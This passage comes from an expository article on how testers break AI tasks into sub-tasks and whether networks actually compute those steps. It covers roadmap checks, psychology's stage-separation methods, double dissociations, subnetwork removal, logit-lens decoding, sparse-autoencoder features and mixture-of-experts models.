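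The post proposes these measures but reports no experiments, and it says any of them might fail to capture a meaningful kind of similarity. It suggests trying them first on artificial tasks whose parts are known. In one design, each task is a chain of simple logical operations, and two tasks are closer if they share more of their opening operations. If a measure couldn't recover these known distances, there would be little reason to trust it on a language model.

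### Checking a list of sub-tasks

Whatever its origin, a list of sub-tasks should meet four conditions before a tester relies on it.

**Each sub-task should be necessary.** One way to check this is to look for correct solutions that skip it. Wang and colleagues did a looser check, searching four models' unaided attempts at 50 problems for the milestone answers. Excluding answers already given in the problem statement, they found 9.4% to 12.5% of the milestone answers, depending on the model, compared with 0.8% to 1.7% in attempts at other problems. This suggests that the models reach some of these results on their own. But a result that appears often may still be avoidable, and the search missed answers written in a different form. Milestones written by a second model, Inkling, matched the attempts about equally well when the team compared answers of similar length, so a problem can have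 more than one reasonable list of milestones.

**The sub-tasks should together be enough to solve the whole task.** Selvaraju and colleagues checked this for questions about pictures by giving people the sub-questions and answers without the picture. In programming, software can do part of this check. For OracleLadder's coding pilot, Wang and colleagues accepted a set of helper functions only if each function passed its own tests and the teacher's full program passed the tests for the whole problem. They got an acceptable set for only ten of the 31 problems.

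**Each sub-task can be checked alone.** Its description must not rely on symbols or facts that appear only in the full task, and its answer must be easy to grade. Grading was a problem with Inkling's first roadmaps, where only 22% of answers were a single value or expression, compared with 98% in GPT-5.4's. More detailed instructions raised Inkling's share to 79%.

The tester reports the granularity, which is how finely the list divides the task. A useful report includes the number of sub-tasks per item and how often the system solves each sub-task alone, because both affect how many items pass the full set of sub-tasks.

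### The same problems with different roadmaps

To measure how much the choice of roadmap matters, Wang and colleagues changed the roadmaps but kept the problems and the tested model, gpt-oss-20b, the same. In one comparison, Inkling wrote a second set of roadmaps. In the other, GPT-5.4 wrote two roadmaps for each problem, one with three large steps and one with eight to ten small ones. As in the main test, a problem counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in eight attempts.

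| | GPT-5.4 and Inkling | Coarse and fine |
|---|---|---|
| Problems compared | 53 | 33 |
| Tested milestones per problem | 2.1 and 6.8 | 2.0 and 8.1 |
| Same outcome with the roadmap | 83% | 85% |
| Same outcome with the roadmap and answers | 87% | 85% |
| Same outcome in both conditions | 77% | 76% |

Agreement of 83–87% is good but not perfect, since the outcomes for a single condition would agree on somewhat more than half of the problems even if they were unrelated. More than half of the disagreements were narrow, in that the model succeeded in one of eight attempts under one roadmap and in none under the other. It therefore seems to matter only modestly who writes the roadmap, or how finely it divides the problem, for whether help enables the model to solve it.

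The diagnosis was much less stable. OracleLadder's gap labels depend partly on whether the model can solve every milestone alone. Wang and colleagues compared the labels that 39 problems received with GPT-5.4's roadmaps and with Inkling's improved ones. The label changed on 17 problems. It stayed the same on the other 22, but gpt-oss-20b had solved all of those without help, so they needed no diagnosis.

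In 11 of the 17 cases, the diagnosis changed from a composition gap to a capability gap. The model failed these problems at every level of help under both roadmaps, and the label changed only because the model had solved all of GPT-5.4's milestones but not all of Inkling's. In three other cases, the model solved the problem without help when it tried again, which is unrelated to the roadmap.

A looser rule required the model to solve only half the milestones alone. Under this rule, the labels agreed on 29 of the 39 problems, including seven of the 17 that the model had failed without help.

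### Why finer divisions are harder to pass

A longer list gives the model more chances to fail at least one part. The difference was large for the 39 problems:

| | GPT-5.4's roadmaps | Inkling's roadmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Tested milestones per problem | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| Milestones solved alone | 94% | 53% |
| Problems with every milestone solved | 35 of 39 | 2 of 39 |

The product rule gives similar results. If a model solves 94% of milestones and problems have 2.2 milestones on average, it would solve every milestone on about 87% of problems (0.94^2.2), or 34 of 39. If it solves 53% of milestones and problems have seven, that falls to about 1% (0.53⁷), or less than one problem.

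By the same arithmetic, if the model had also solved 94% of Inkling's milestones, it would have solved all seven on about 65% of problems, or 25 of 39. Roughly that much of the drop comes from the number of milestones, and the rest comes from the lower success rate on each one.

This lower rate is surprising, since smaller steps should usually be easier, but the two sets of roadmaps differed in other ways. The problems were selected because a smaller model could solve all of GPT-5.4's milestones, while Inkling's milestones were not screened this way. More of Inkling's answers were also hard to grade automatically. The comparison between coarse and fine roadmaps would have isolated the effect of step size better, but Wang and colleagues report only how often the model solved those problems with help, not how the diagnoses changed.

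Granularity can also change the composition gap even if the model stays the same. If the only sub-task on the list is the whole task, the gap is zero by definition. If the tester adds a connecting step to the list, failures at that step no longer count as failures to combine the parts. In the running-sum experiment, for example, a model that could look up numbers and add them but lost track of the total would show a composition gap. If the tester added keeping the total as a third sub-task, and the model failed it, the same error would count as a failed part.

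## Whether the network itself works by the same sub-tasks

A list of sub-tasks can pass all of these checks and still describe steps that the network doesn't take. To show that a sub-task is a separate process inside a network, a researcher has to change the process, remove it, or observe it without the others. Psychologists faced the same problem earlier with the human mind. Their methods also apply to networks, and researchers who use them can make the same mistakes.

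### Subtracting a step

In 1868 Donders proposed timing a mental process by comparing two tasks, only one of which needs it. Suppose people take 220 milliseconds to press a button when any light comes on, and 300 milliseconds when they must press it only for a red light. The subtraction method attributes the extra 80 milliseconds to telling the colours apart.

Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, lists the assumptions behind this. The easier task uses a process α, the harder task uses the same α plus a process β, and their contributions to the measurement add up. Then

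M₁ = u(α), M₂ = u(α) + u(β), so u(β) = M₂ − M₁.

The method therefore assumes that adding a step leaves the other steps unchanged. If people watch the light more carefully when its colour matters, α differs between the tasks and the 80-millisecond difference no longer measures β. This error can't be detected from the two measurements, because subtracting one from the other gives a number whether or not α stayed the same.

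Substitution experiments depend on a similar assumption. When a tester supplies the director's name, the rise in the score shows how much the director step lowered it only if the model handles the birth year as it did before. This assumption did not hold in the chemistry experiment, because models that received the ideal paragraphs also wrote less before they answered.

### Changing one step at a time

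Sternberg instead proposes studying a single task and varying its conditions. Two processes count as separate if an experimenter can change each one without changing the other, a criterion called separate modifiability. This requires one factor that affects only the first process and another that affects only the second.

In one of Sternberg's examples, an experiment by Smulders and colleagues, people read a digit that told them which hand to respond with. The experimenters varied how easy the digit was to read and whether the response took one keystroke or three. They also recorded brain activity, which let them split the reaction time at the moment the motor cortex began to favour one hand.

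| Change | Added time before that moment | Added time after it |
|---|---|---|
| Digit harder to read | 34 ms | 1 ms |
| Three keystrokes instead of one | 4 ms | 21 ms |

Each change slowed one part of the process and had almost no effect on the other, which is good evidence for two separate stages.

Often only the total time is available. For this case, Sternberg's *The discovery of processing stages* (1969) introduced a method that looks for factors whose effects on the total add up. In the digit experiment, the two changes added 34 and 25 milliseconds to the reaction time. If the stages run one after the other, both changes together should add 59 milliseconds. The measured increase differed from that by only about 2 milliseconds.

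Henson objects in *How to discover modules in mind and brain* that additive effects on a single total don't show that more than one module is involved. One process could take longer for two unrelated reasons, and the delays might happen to add up.

For success rates, the corresponding rule is multiplication. Suppose a model answers 90% of film questions correctly. Using more obscure films alone lowers this to 72%, and using directors whose birth dates are harder to find alone lowers it to 45%. If each change affects only one of two independent steps, both together should give 36% (90% × 0.8 × 0.5). A different result would be evidence against this assumption, but 36% wouldn't prove it, for the reason Henson gives.

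The claim that a factor has no effect also needs precise data. In another of Sternberg's examples, a factor seemed to change a process by only 2.5 milliseconds, but with six participants the true effect could have been as large as 15 milliseconds. Sternberg recommends deciding how large an effect must be to matter, then showing that the true effect is probably smaller.

The training experiment by Yu and colleagues provides half of such a test for language models, because the training changed how well a model combined facts but barely changed its knowledge of them. The other half would need a change that affects the model's knowledge of facts but not its ability to combine them.

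### Plaut's damaged network

Neuropsychologists, who study the effects of brain damage, usually compare different tasks instead of varying one. They call it a dissociation when a patient does much worse on one task than another. A dissociation alone is weak evidence that the tasks rely on separate processes. Someone with an injured knee may walk normally but run badly, because running puts more strain on the same knee.

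A double dissociation is a pair of patients with opposite patterns of impairment. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria cites one patient who read 55% of abstract words but 36% of concrete ones, and another who read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones. One kind of word being harder can't explain both patients, so researchers traditionally took such pairs as evidence that the mind has a separate module for each task.

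In 1995 Plaut used a neural network to show that this inference can fail. The network learned to read 40 words by converting letters into meanings and meanings into sounds. It had "clean-up" units, which turned a roughly correct meaning into the exact one. The network relied on these units more for concrete words than for abstract words, because concrete words had more features of meaning.

When Plaut removed connections leading from the letters, the damage mainly impaired the network's reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired its reading of concrete words. This was a double dissociation, even though the network had no module for either kind of word and used both sets of connections to read both kinds.

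Bullinaria regards this as partly a dispute about terminology, since the two damaged locations had different functions and could be called modules. However, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, found the same pattern after damage to a single location. They trained ten simpler networks, made ten copies of each and randomly removed connections between letters and meanings. Most damaged copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the units for meaning impaired mainly concrete words.

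Chance alone may produce such opposites. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that they can be the two tails of a bell curve, since random damage will impair performance on one kind of word more in some copies of the network and on the other kind more in others. A researcher who picks the two most contrasting cases from a large group will then find a double dissociation.

Bullinaria warns that small networks exaggerate this effect, because a single unit can matter so much that it acts as a module. In Bullinaria's simulations, apparent double dissociations disappeared as the networks grew, leaving only the tendency to lose irregular items first. Even this tendency depended on the training data, since a frequent irregular item could outlast a rare regular one.

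Differences in training can also produce opposite failures. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained a single network to form the past tense of English verbs. It normally got every verb right. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions right. When they kept all the connections but hid the regular ending 60% of the time during training, it got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions right.

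In the first section's film example, one model gets only directors wrong and the other gets only birth years wrong, which is also a double dissociation. These opposite failures show that the two sub-tasks depend differently on something, possibly the training data, but they don't show that either model has a separate process for naming directors. Chater similarly concludes that double dissociation is not, in general, a reliable way to discover the structure of the mind, and that each case needs other evidence.

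### Finding a subroutine and removing it

Researchers can examine a neural network more directly than a brain, because they can read and change every connection. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) uses this access to test whether networks divide a task into the parts that a person would.

In one of their tasks, a network sees four images, each containing two shapes. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The network has to pick the image that breaks this rule. It could check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or it could learn what the whole arrangement looks like without separating the two conditions. Lepori and colleagues call each condition a subroutine. To look for the "inside" subroutine, they did the following:

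1. They trained a network on the whole task and then froze its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections.
2. They searched for a subset of the weights that could distinguish inside from outside when all the other weights in the searched layers were set to zero.
3. They tested this subnetwork on images that broke only the "inside" condition and on images that broke only the "touching" condition.
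4. They restored the original network, removed the subnetwork's weights and ran the same two tests on what was left.

The search in step 2 is a form of pruning. If w stands for the frozen weights and m for a mask with a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight removed, the search tries to minimise

error on the subroutine (w ⊙ m) + λ × number of weights kept,

where ⊙ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask and λ sets the penalty for keeping a weight. Trying every possible mask would take far too long, so the search starts with values between 0 and 1 and gradually pushes them towards one or the other.

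If the network handles the two conditions separately, the subnetwork should do well on "inside" and badly on "touching", and the rest of the network should do the reverse. If the network has learned only the whole arrangement, the two scores should be about equal in both tests.

The experiments covered three visual tasks and two grammatical ones. Each visual task paired two of three conditions, "inside", "touching" and "number of shapes". In one grammatical task, the subroutines were checking whether the subject of a sentence was singular and checking whether the verb was. The visual tasks used two versions of ResNet50, an image-recognition network, and the grammatical tasks used BERT-Small, a small language model. A third type of image network, the vision transformer, never learned the tasks well enough to be tested.

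In all 16 combinations of network, task and subroutine, the subnetwork did significantly better on its own condition than on the other. When the subnetwork was removed, the remaining network's performance differed significantly between the two conditions in 8 of the 16. The clearest visual case was "inside" with "number of shapes", where ResNet50 seemed to handle both conditions separately. When the task paired "touching" with "number of shapes", it seemed to handle only "touching" separately.

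A control experiment shows why removal is the more important test. Lepori and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks with random weights, and it still found subnetworks that could do one subroutine and not the other. A large enough set of random weights evidently contains many such subsets, so finding one is weak evidence of what training produced. But removing these subnetworks didn't give the expected pattern. In ResNet50, for instance, accuracy fell to chance on both conditions.

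For three of ResNet50's six subroutines, the trained networks didn't differ significantly from the random ones: both subroutines of the "inside" and "touching" task, and "number of shapes" when paired with "touching". The evidence for separate subroutines in ResNet50 is therefore weak for the task that best illustrates the method.

The search was also biased towards finding a separation. For each trained network and subroutine, the experimenters tried 24 settings and kept the one that gave the largest difference in the expected direction after removal, as long as the subnetwork was at least 90% accurate. They chose the settings on separate validation data, which limits the bias, but they reused those settings for the random networks instead of running a new search. The results are good evidence that some networks can be divided along these lines, but weaker evidence that this is the most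 natural way to divide them.

The subnetworks varied widely in size. In BERT-Small, they contained between about 0.2% and 40% of the weights that the search covered. A subnetwork with 40% of those weights may be separable, but it is hardly small enough for an engineer to inspect.

Pretraining BERT-Small on general text made the separation more consistent across the grammatical tasks, but pretraining ResNet50 on images from the three visual tasks had no clear benefit. The method requires researchers to name the subroutines in advance, so they can't use it to find a division that nobody thought of.

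### Decoding the intermediate answer

Another approach is to look for the intermediate answer while a model works. Khandelwal and Pavlick did this for the two-step tasks they had used to measure the composition gap. They focused on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and items where it could do each step separately.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. After the last layer, the model converts these numbers into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens, the main decoding method in the study, applies the same conversion to the numbers from earlier layers. This gives a ranking of tokens at each layer, as if that layer were the last.

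Khandelwal and Pavlick recorded the reciprocal rank of the intermediate answer. Reciprocal rank is 1 for an answer ranked first, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. In one task, the model receives an English word and must give the Spanish for its opposite. For "bogus", the intermediate answer is "authentic" and the final answer is "auténtico". The English opposite typically rose to a high rank in the middle layers, before the Spanish word did. This order is expected if the model finds the opposite and then translates it.

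On the film question, the decoder found no sign of directors before the birth years, even when the model answered correctly. Given *Cape Fear*, a model working in two steps should produce "Martin Scorsese" before 1942. The two tasks have the same formal structure, yet the model seems to solve the other one in two steps and to answer the film question directly.

Most items fell clearly into one group or the other, with the highest reciprocal rank of the intermediate answer either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 for 82% of them. Some tasks, such as adding 100 to a number and then doubling it, had items in both groups.

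Across tasks, the presence of an intermediate answer was only weakly correlated with accuracy, accounting for about 22% of its variation (r² = 0.22). The intermediate answer was often visible even when the model got the final answer wrong, so a model can compute the right intermediate result and still fail to use it.

### Why some tasks skip a step

The route a model takes may depend on how it represents the inputs and outputs. A language model has a list of numbers, or embedding, for each token it can read and another for each token it can produce. For some tasks, adding one fixed list of numbers to the embedding of any input brings it close to the embedding of the right output. This shift is a translation in the geometric sense.

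Khandelwal and Pavlick estimated the best shift for each task from 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better the shift worked, the less visible the intermediate answer was, with an r² of 0.65 across the 12 tasks that had enough correct answers to analyse. The average r² across the five models they tested, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, was 0.66. They suggest that models go directly to the answer when training has given them a simple representation of the whole task, and otherwise work through the steps.

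The correlation doesn't prove this explanation. Birth years are also a narrow set of similar answers, so one fixed shift might bring every film close to a plausible year without picking out the right one. The measure could then partly reflect how similar a task's answers are to each other. With a different decoding method, the r² for Llama 3 fell to 0.30.

### What failing to decode a step proves

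The logit lens can miss information that a model stores in a form unlike its output. It also checks for only the first token of each answer, such as "Martin", so it might miss a representation of Scorsese that isn't tied to his first name. The model may therefore have identified the director even when the lens doesn't detect him.

Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with a second decoder. It inserts the numbers from one run of the model into another run whose prompt repeats tokens, then records which token the model produces. The results were broadly similar, which makes it less likely that the missing steps are an artefact of one decoder. However, both decoders read the information out as tokens.

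Decoding can also find information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, the researchers took the numbers from a point where an intermediate answer was visible and inserted them into a run on a different task. For example, they moved the numbers from a run that was finding the German for the opposite of one word into a run that was finding the Spanish for the opposite of another.

The insertion almost eliminated the original Spanish answer and made the Spanish translation of the *other* word's opposite more likely. The inserted numbers came from a run that was producing German, so they probably didn't contain that Spanish word. They most likely encoded the English opposite, which the receiving run then translated into Spanish. This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate answer in this task.

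The evidence from other tasks is weaker. The effects were smaller for questions about the headquarters or chief executive of a product's company, although they were larger on items where the company was visible than on those where it wasn't. In the arithmetic tasks, the insertion may only have carried over a finished answer. The experiment changed one location at a time, so it can't rule out a hidden intermediate answer somewhere else.

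The wording of the prompt may matter too. Khandelwal and Pavlick's prompts contained worked examples but usually didn't name the steps, to avoid encouraging the model to follow them. A question that mentions "the director of this film" might lead the same model to work out who the director is. Some earlier studies used prompts that named both steps, and one study with a different set of tasks consistently found intermediate answers.

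### When failing a sub-task explains nothing

If a model goes directly from a film to the director's birth year, without using the director's name, its ability to name the director may not affect whether it gets the year right. Suppose it answers 1950 for *Cape Fear* and also can't name the director. Not knowing the name wouldn't explain the wrong answer, and teaching the model more film credits may not correct the year.

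The same problem affects the composition gap. A model may correctly name a film's director and give that director's birth year when asked separately, but give the wrong year when asked when the film's director was born. The error may come from a wrong direct association between the film and a year, rather than from a failure to combine the two facts. A substitution experiment can show that supplying the director's name helps, but the name may help by letting the model use a different method rather than by fixing the one it used before.

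These findings apply to models that answer immediately. When a model reasons in writing, it can write out the director's name and then read it back, so the tester can inspect and correct this intermediate result. The tester still has to check whether changing that text changes the final answer.

### Parts that serve several sub-tasks

A network may carry out a sub-task without having a part that does only that sub-task. This is entanglement within a single network, and it limits what we can learn by removing a part.

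One cause is that a network can reuse patterns of activity. The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills* describes an experiment in which Driscoll and colleagues trained one network on 15 tasks, such as remembering something or responding to a signal as quickly as possible. The network developed patterns that it used in several tasks, so two tasks that needed working memory, for instance, could share the pattern that stored the memory. When the researchers deleted a cluster of units, performance fell only on the tasks that relied on that cluster's patterns.

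This is a tidy form of entanglement because the shared parts had recognisable functions. But damage to the memory pattern would lower several scores at once, and a tester who saw only the scores might conclude that each of those tasks had its own fault.

Networks don't always reuse parts where they could. Lepori and colleagues cite a study by Csordás and colleagues in which a network trained on both addition and multiplication developed a different subnetwork for each. In other tasks from that study, a subnetwork that could solve one portion of the data often failed on another portion that required the same operations.

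Redundancy causes the opposite problem. Suppose two parts of a network can each identify the director. A researcher who removes one at a time will see no change, because the other still works, and will conclude that neither matters. A later layer could also compensate for the loss of an earlier one, with the same effect. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and networks trained with it are harder to damage by removing a subnetwork. Lepori and colleagues therefore trained their visual networks without dropout to try to limit this robustness.

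Entanglement can also occur within single neurons, because a network can represent more features than it has neurons. Suppose it represents three features with two neurons, using these directions:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The network can usually tell the features apart if only one is present at a time. But removing neuron 1 erases feature A and also distorts B and C. If each feature belongs to a different sub-task, removing this neuron affects all three sub-tasks.

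### A feature that predicted failure but didn't cause it

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate features that share neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) used one to look for the causes of failure in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. At the layer studied, GPT-2 small represents each token with 768 numbers, and the autoencoder's list has 24,576 features.

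The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". It succeeded on 239 of 300 prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi then compared how active the features were when the model succeeded and when it failed.

The feature that best distinguished failures from successes was 56 times as active on failures. An automatic description linked it to cryptographic keys. It was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model failed 42 of the 45 prompts with that object, compared with 19 of the other 255. An appealing explanation is that the model confused door keys with encryption keys, which interfered with choosing the name.

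Three checks failed to support this explanation:

- Removing the feature's contribution should have helped the model if the feature caused the failures. Accuracy on the "keys" prompts instead fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two.
- A simple classifier predicted failure as well from the original 768 numbers as from the 100 most informative features, so the features added a readable description but no predictive power.
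- When the experimenters generated new sets of prompts with different random seeds, the model still failed 75% to 93% of the "keys" prompts, but a different feature came out on top in each of the four new sets' rankings than in the original.

The failed removal rules out the simplest explanation, that this one feature at this layer is enough to cause the failure. The cause could still lie in the network's features. Several features may contribute together, or the damage may occur in an earlier layer.

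The most reliable finding, that the word "keys" makes the model fail, came from sorting the prompts by object, which requires no access to the network's internals. Excluding the "keys" prompts reduced the number of features that differed significantly between successes and failures from 146 to five. The scoring counts any first word other than the right name as a failure, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean the model chose the wrong person.

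GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. Moghadasi and Ghaderi cite 2025 work in which Anthropic traced computations in larger models and argued that those models plan ahead when writing poetry and use concepts shared between languages. This suggests that larger models also have intermediate states worth looking for, but those states may not match the sub-tasks on a tester's list.

### Networks with built-in experts

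Engineers can also try to build the separation into a network. A mixture-of-experts model contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each expert contributes to the output for a given input. If the gate divided the work sensibly, a tester could trace an error to the gate's choice of expert or to the expert itself.

In *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks* (2021), Krishnamurthy and Watkins tested whether this happens. They first trained networks with two experts on a simple problem, sorting points on a plane into six groups. Only one of the four training methods they tried consistently led the gate to give each expert its own set of groups.

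Even the best method failed on images of handwritten digits. The model classified the digits accurately, but it used only three of its five experts and sent most images to one of them. It divided the 7s and the 9s between two experts. When the researchers mixed digits with pictures of clothing, the gate assigned sandals and the digit 4 to the same expert.

A clean division was possible, however. The researchers trained five experts, each on a different pair of digits, and then trained a gate to choose among them. The gate learned to send each digit to the right expert. When they kept this gate and trained new experts from scratch, the resulting model made fewer errors on new images than one whose gate and experts had been trained together. Joint training had therefore failed to find the more accurate division.

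These were small image classifiers, so the results may not apply to the mixture-of-experts designs used in large language models. The experts were also neatly divided by type of input, not by step of the task. An expert for the digits 0 and 1 performs every step of recognising them. If it makes mistakes, the tester learns which digits it gets wrong, but not whether it failed to detect the strokes or misjudged the shape they form.
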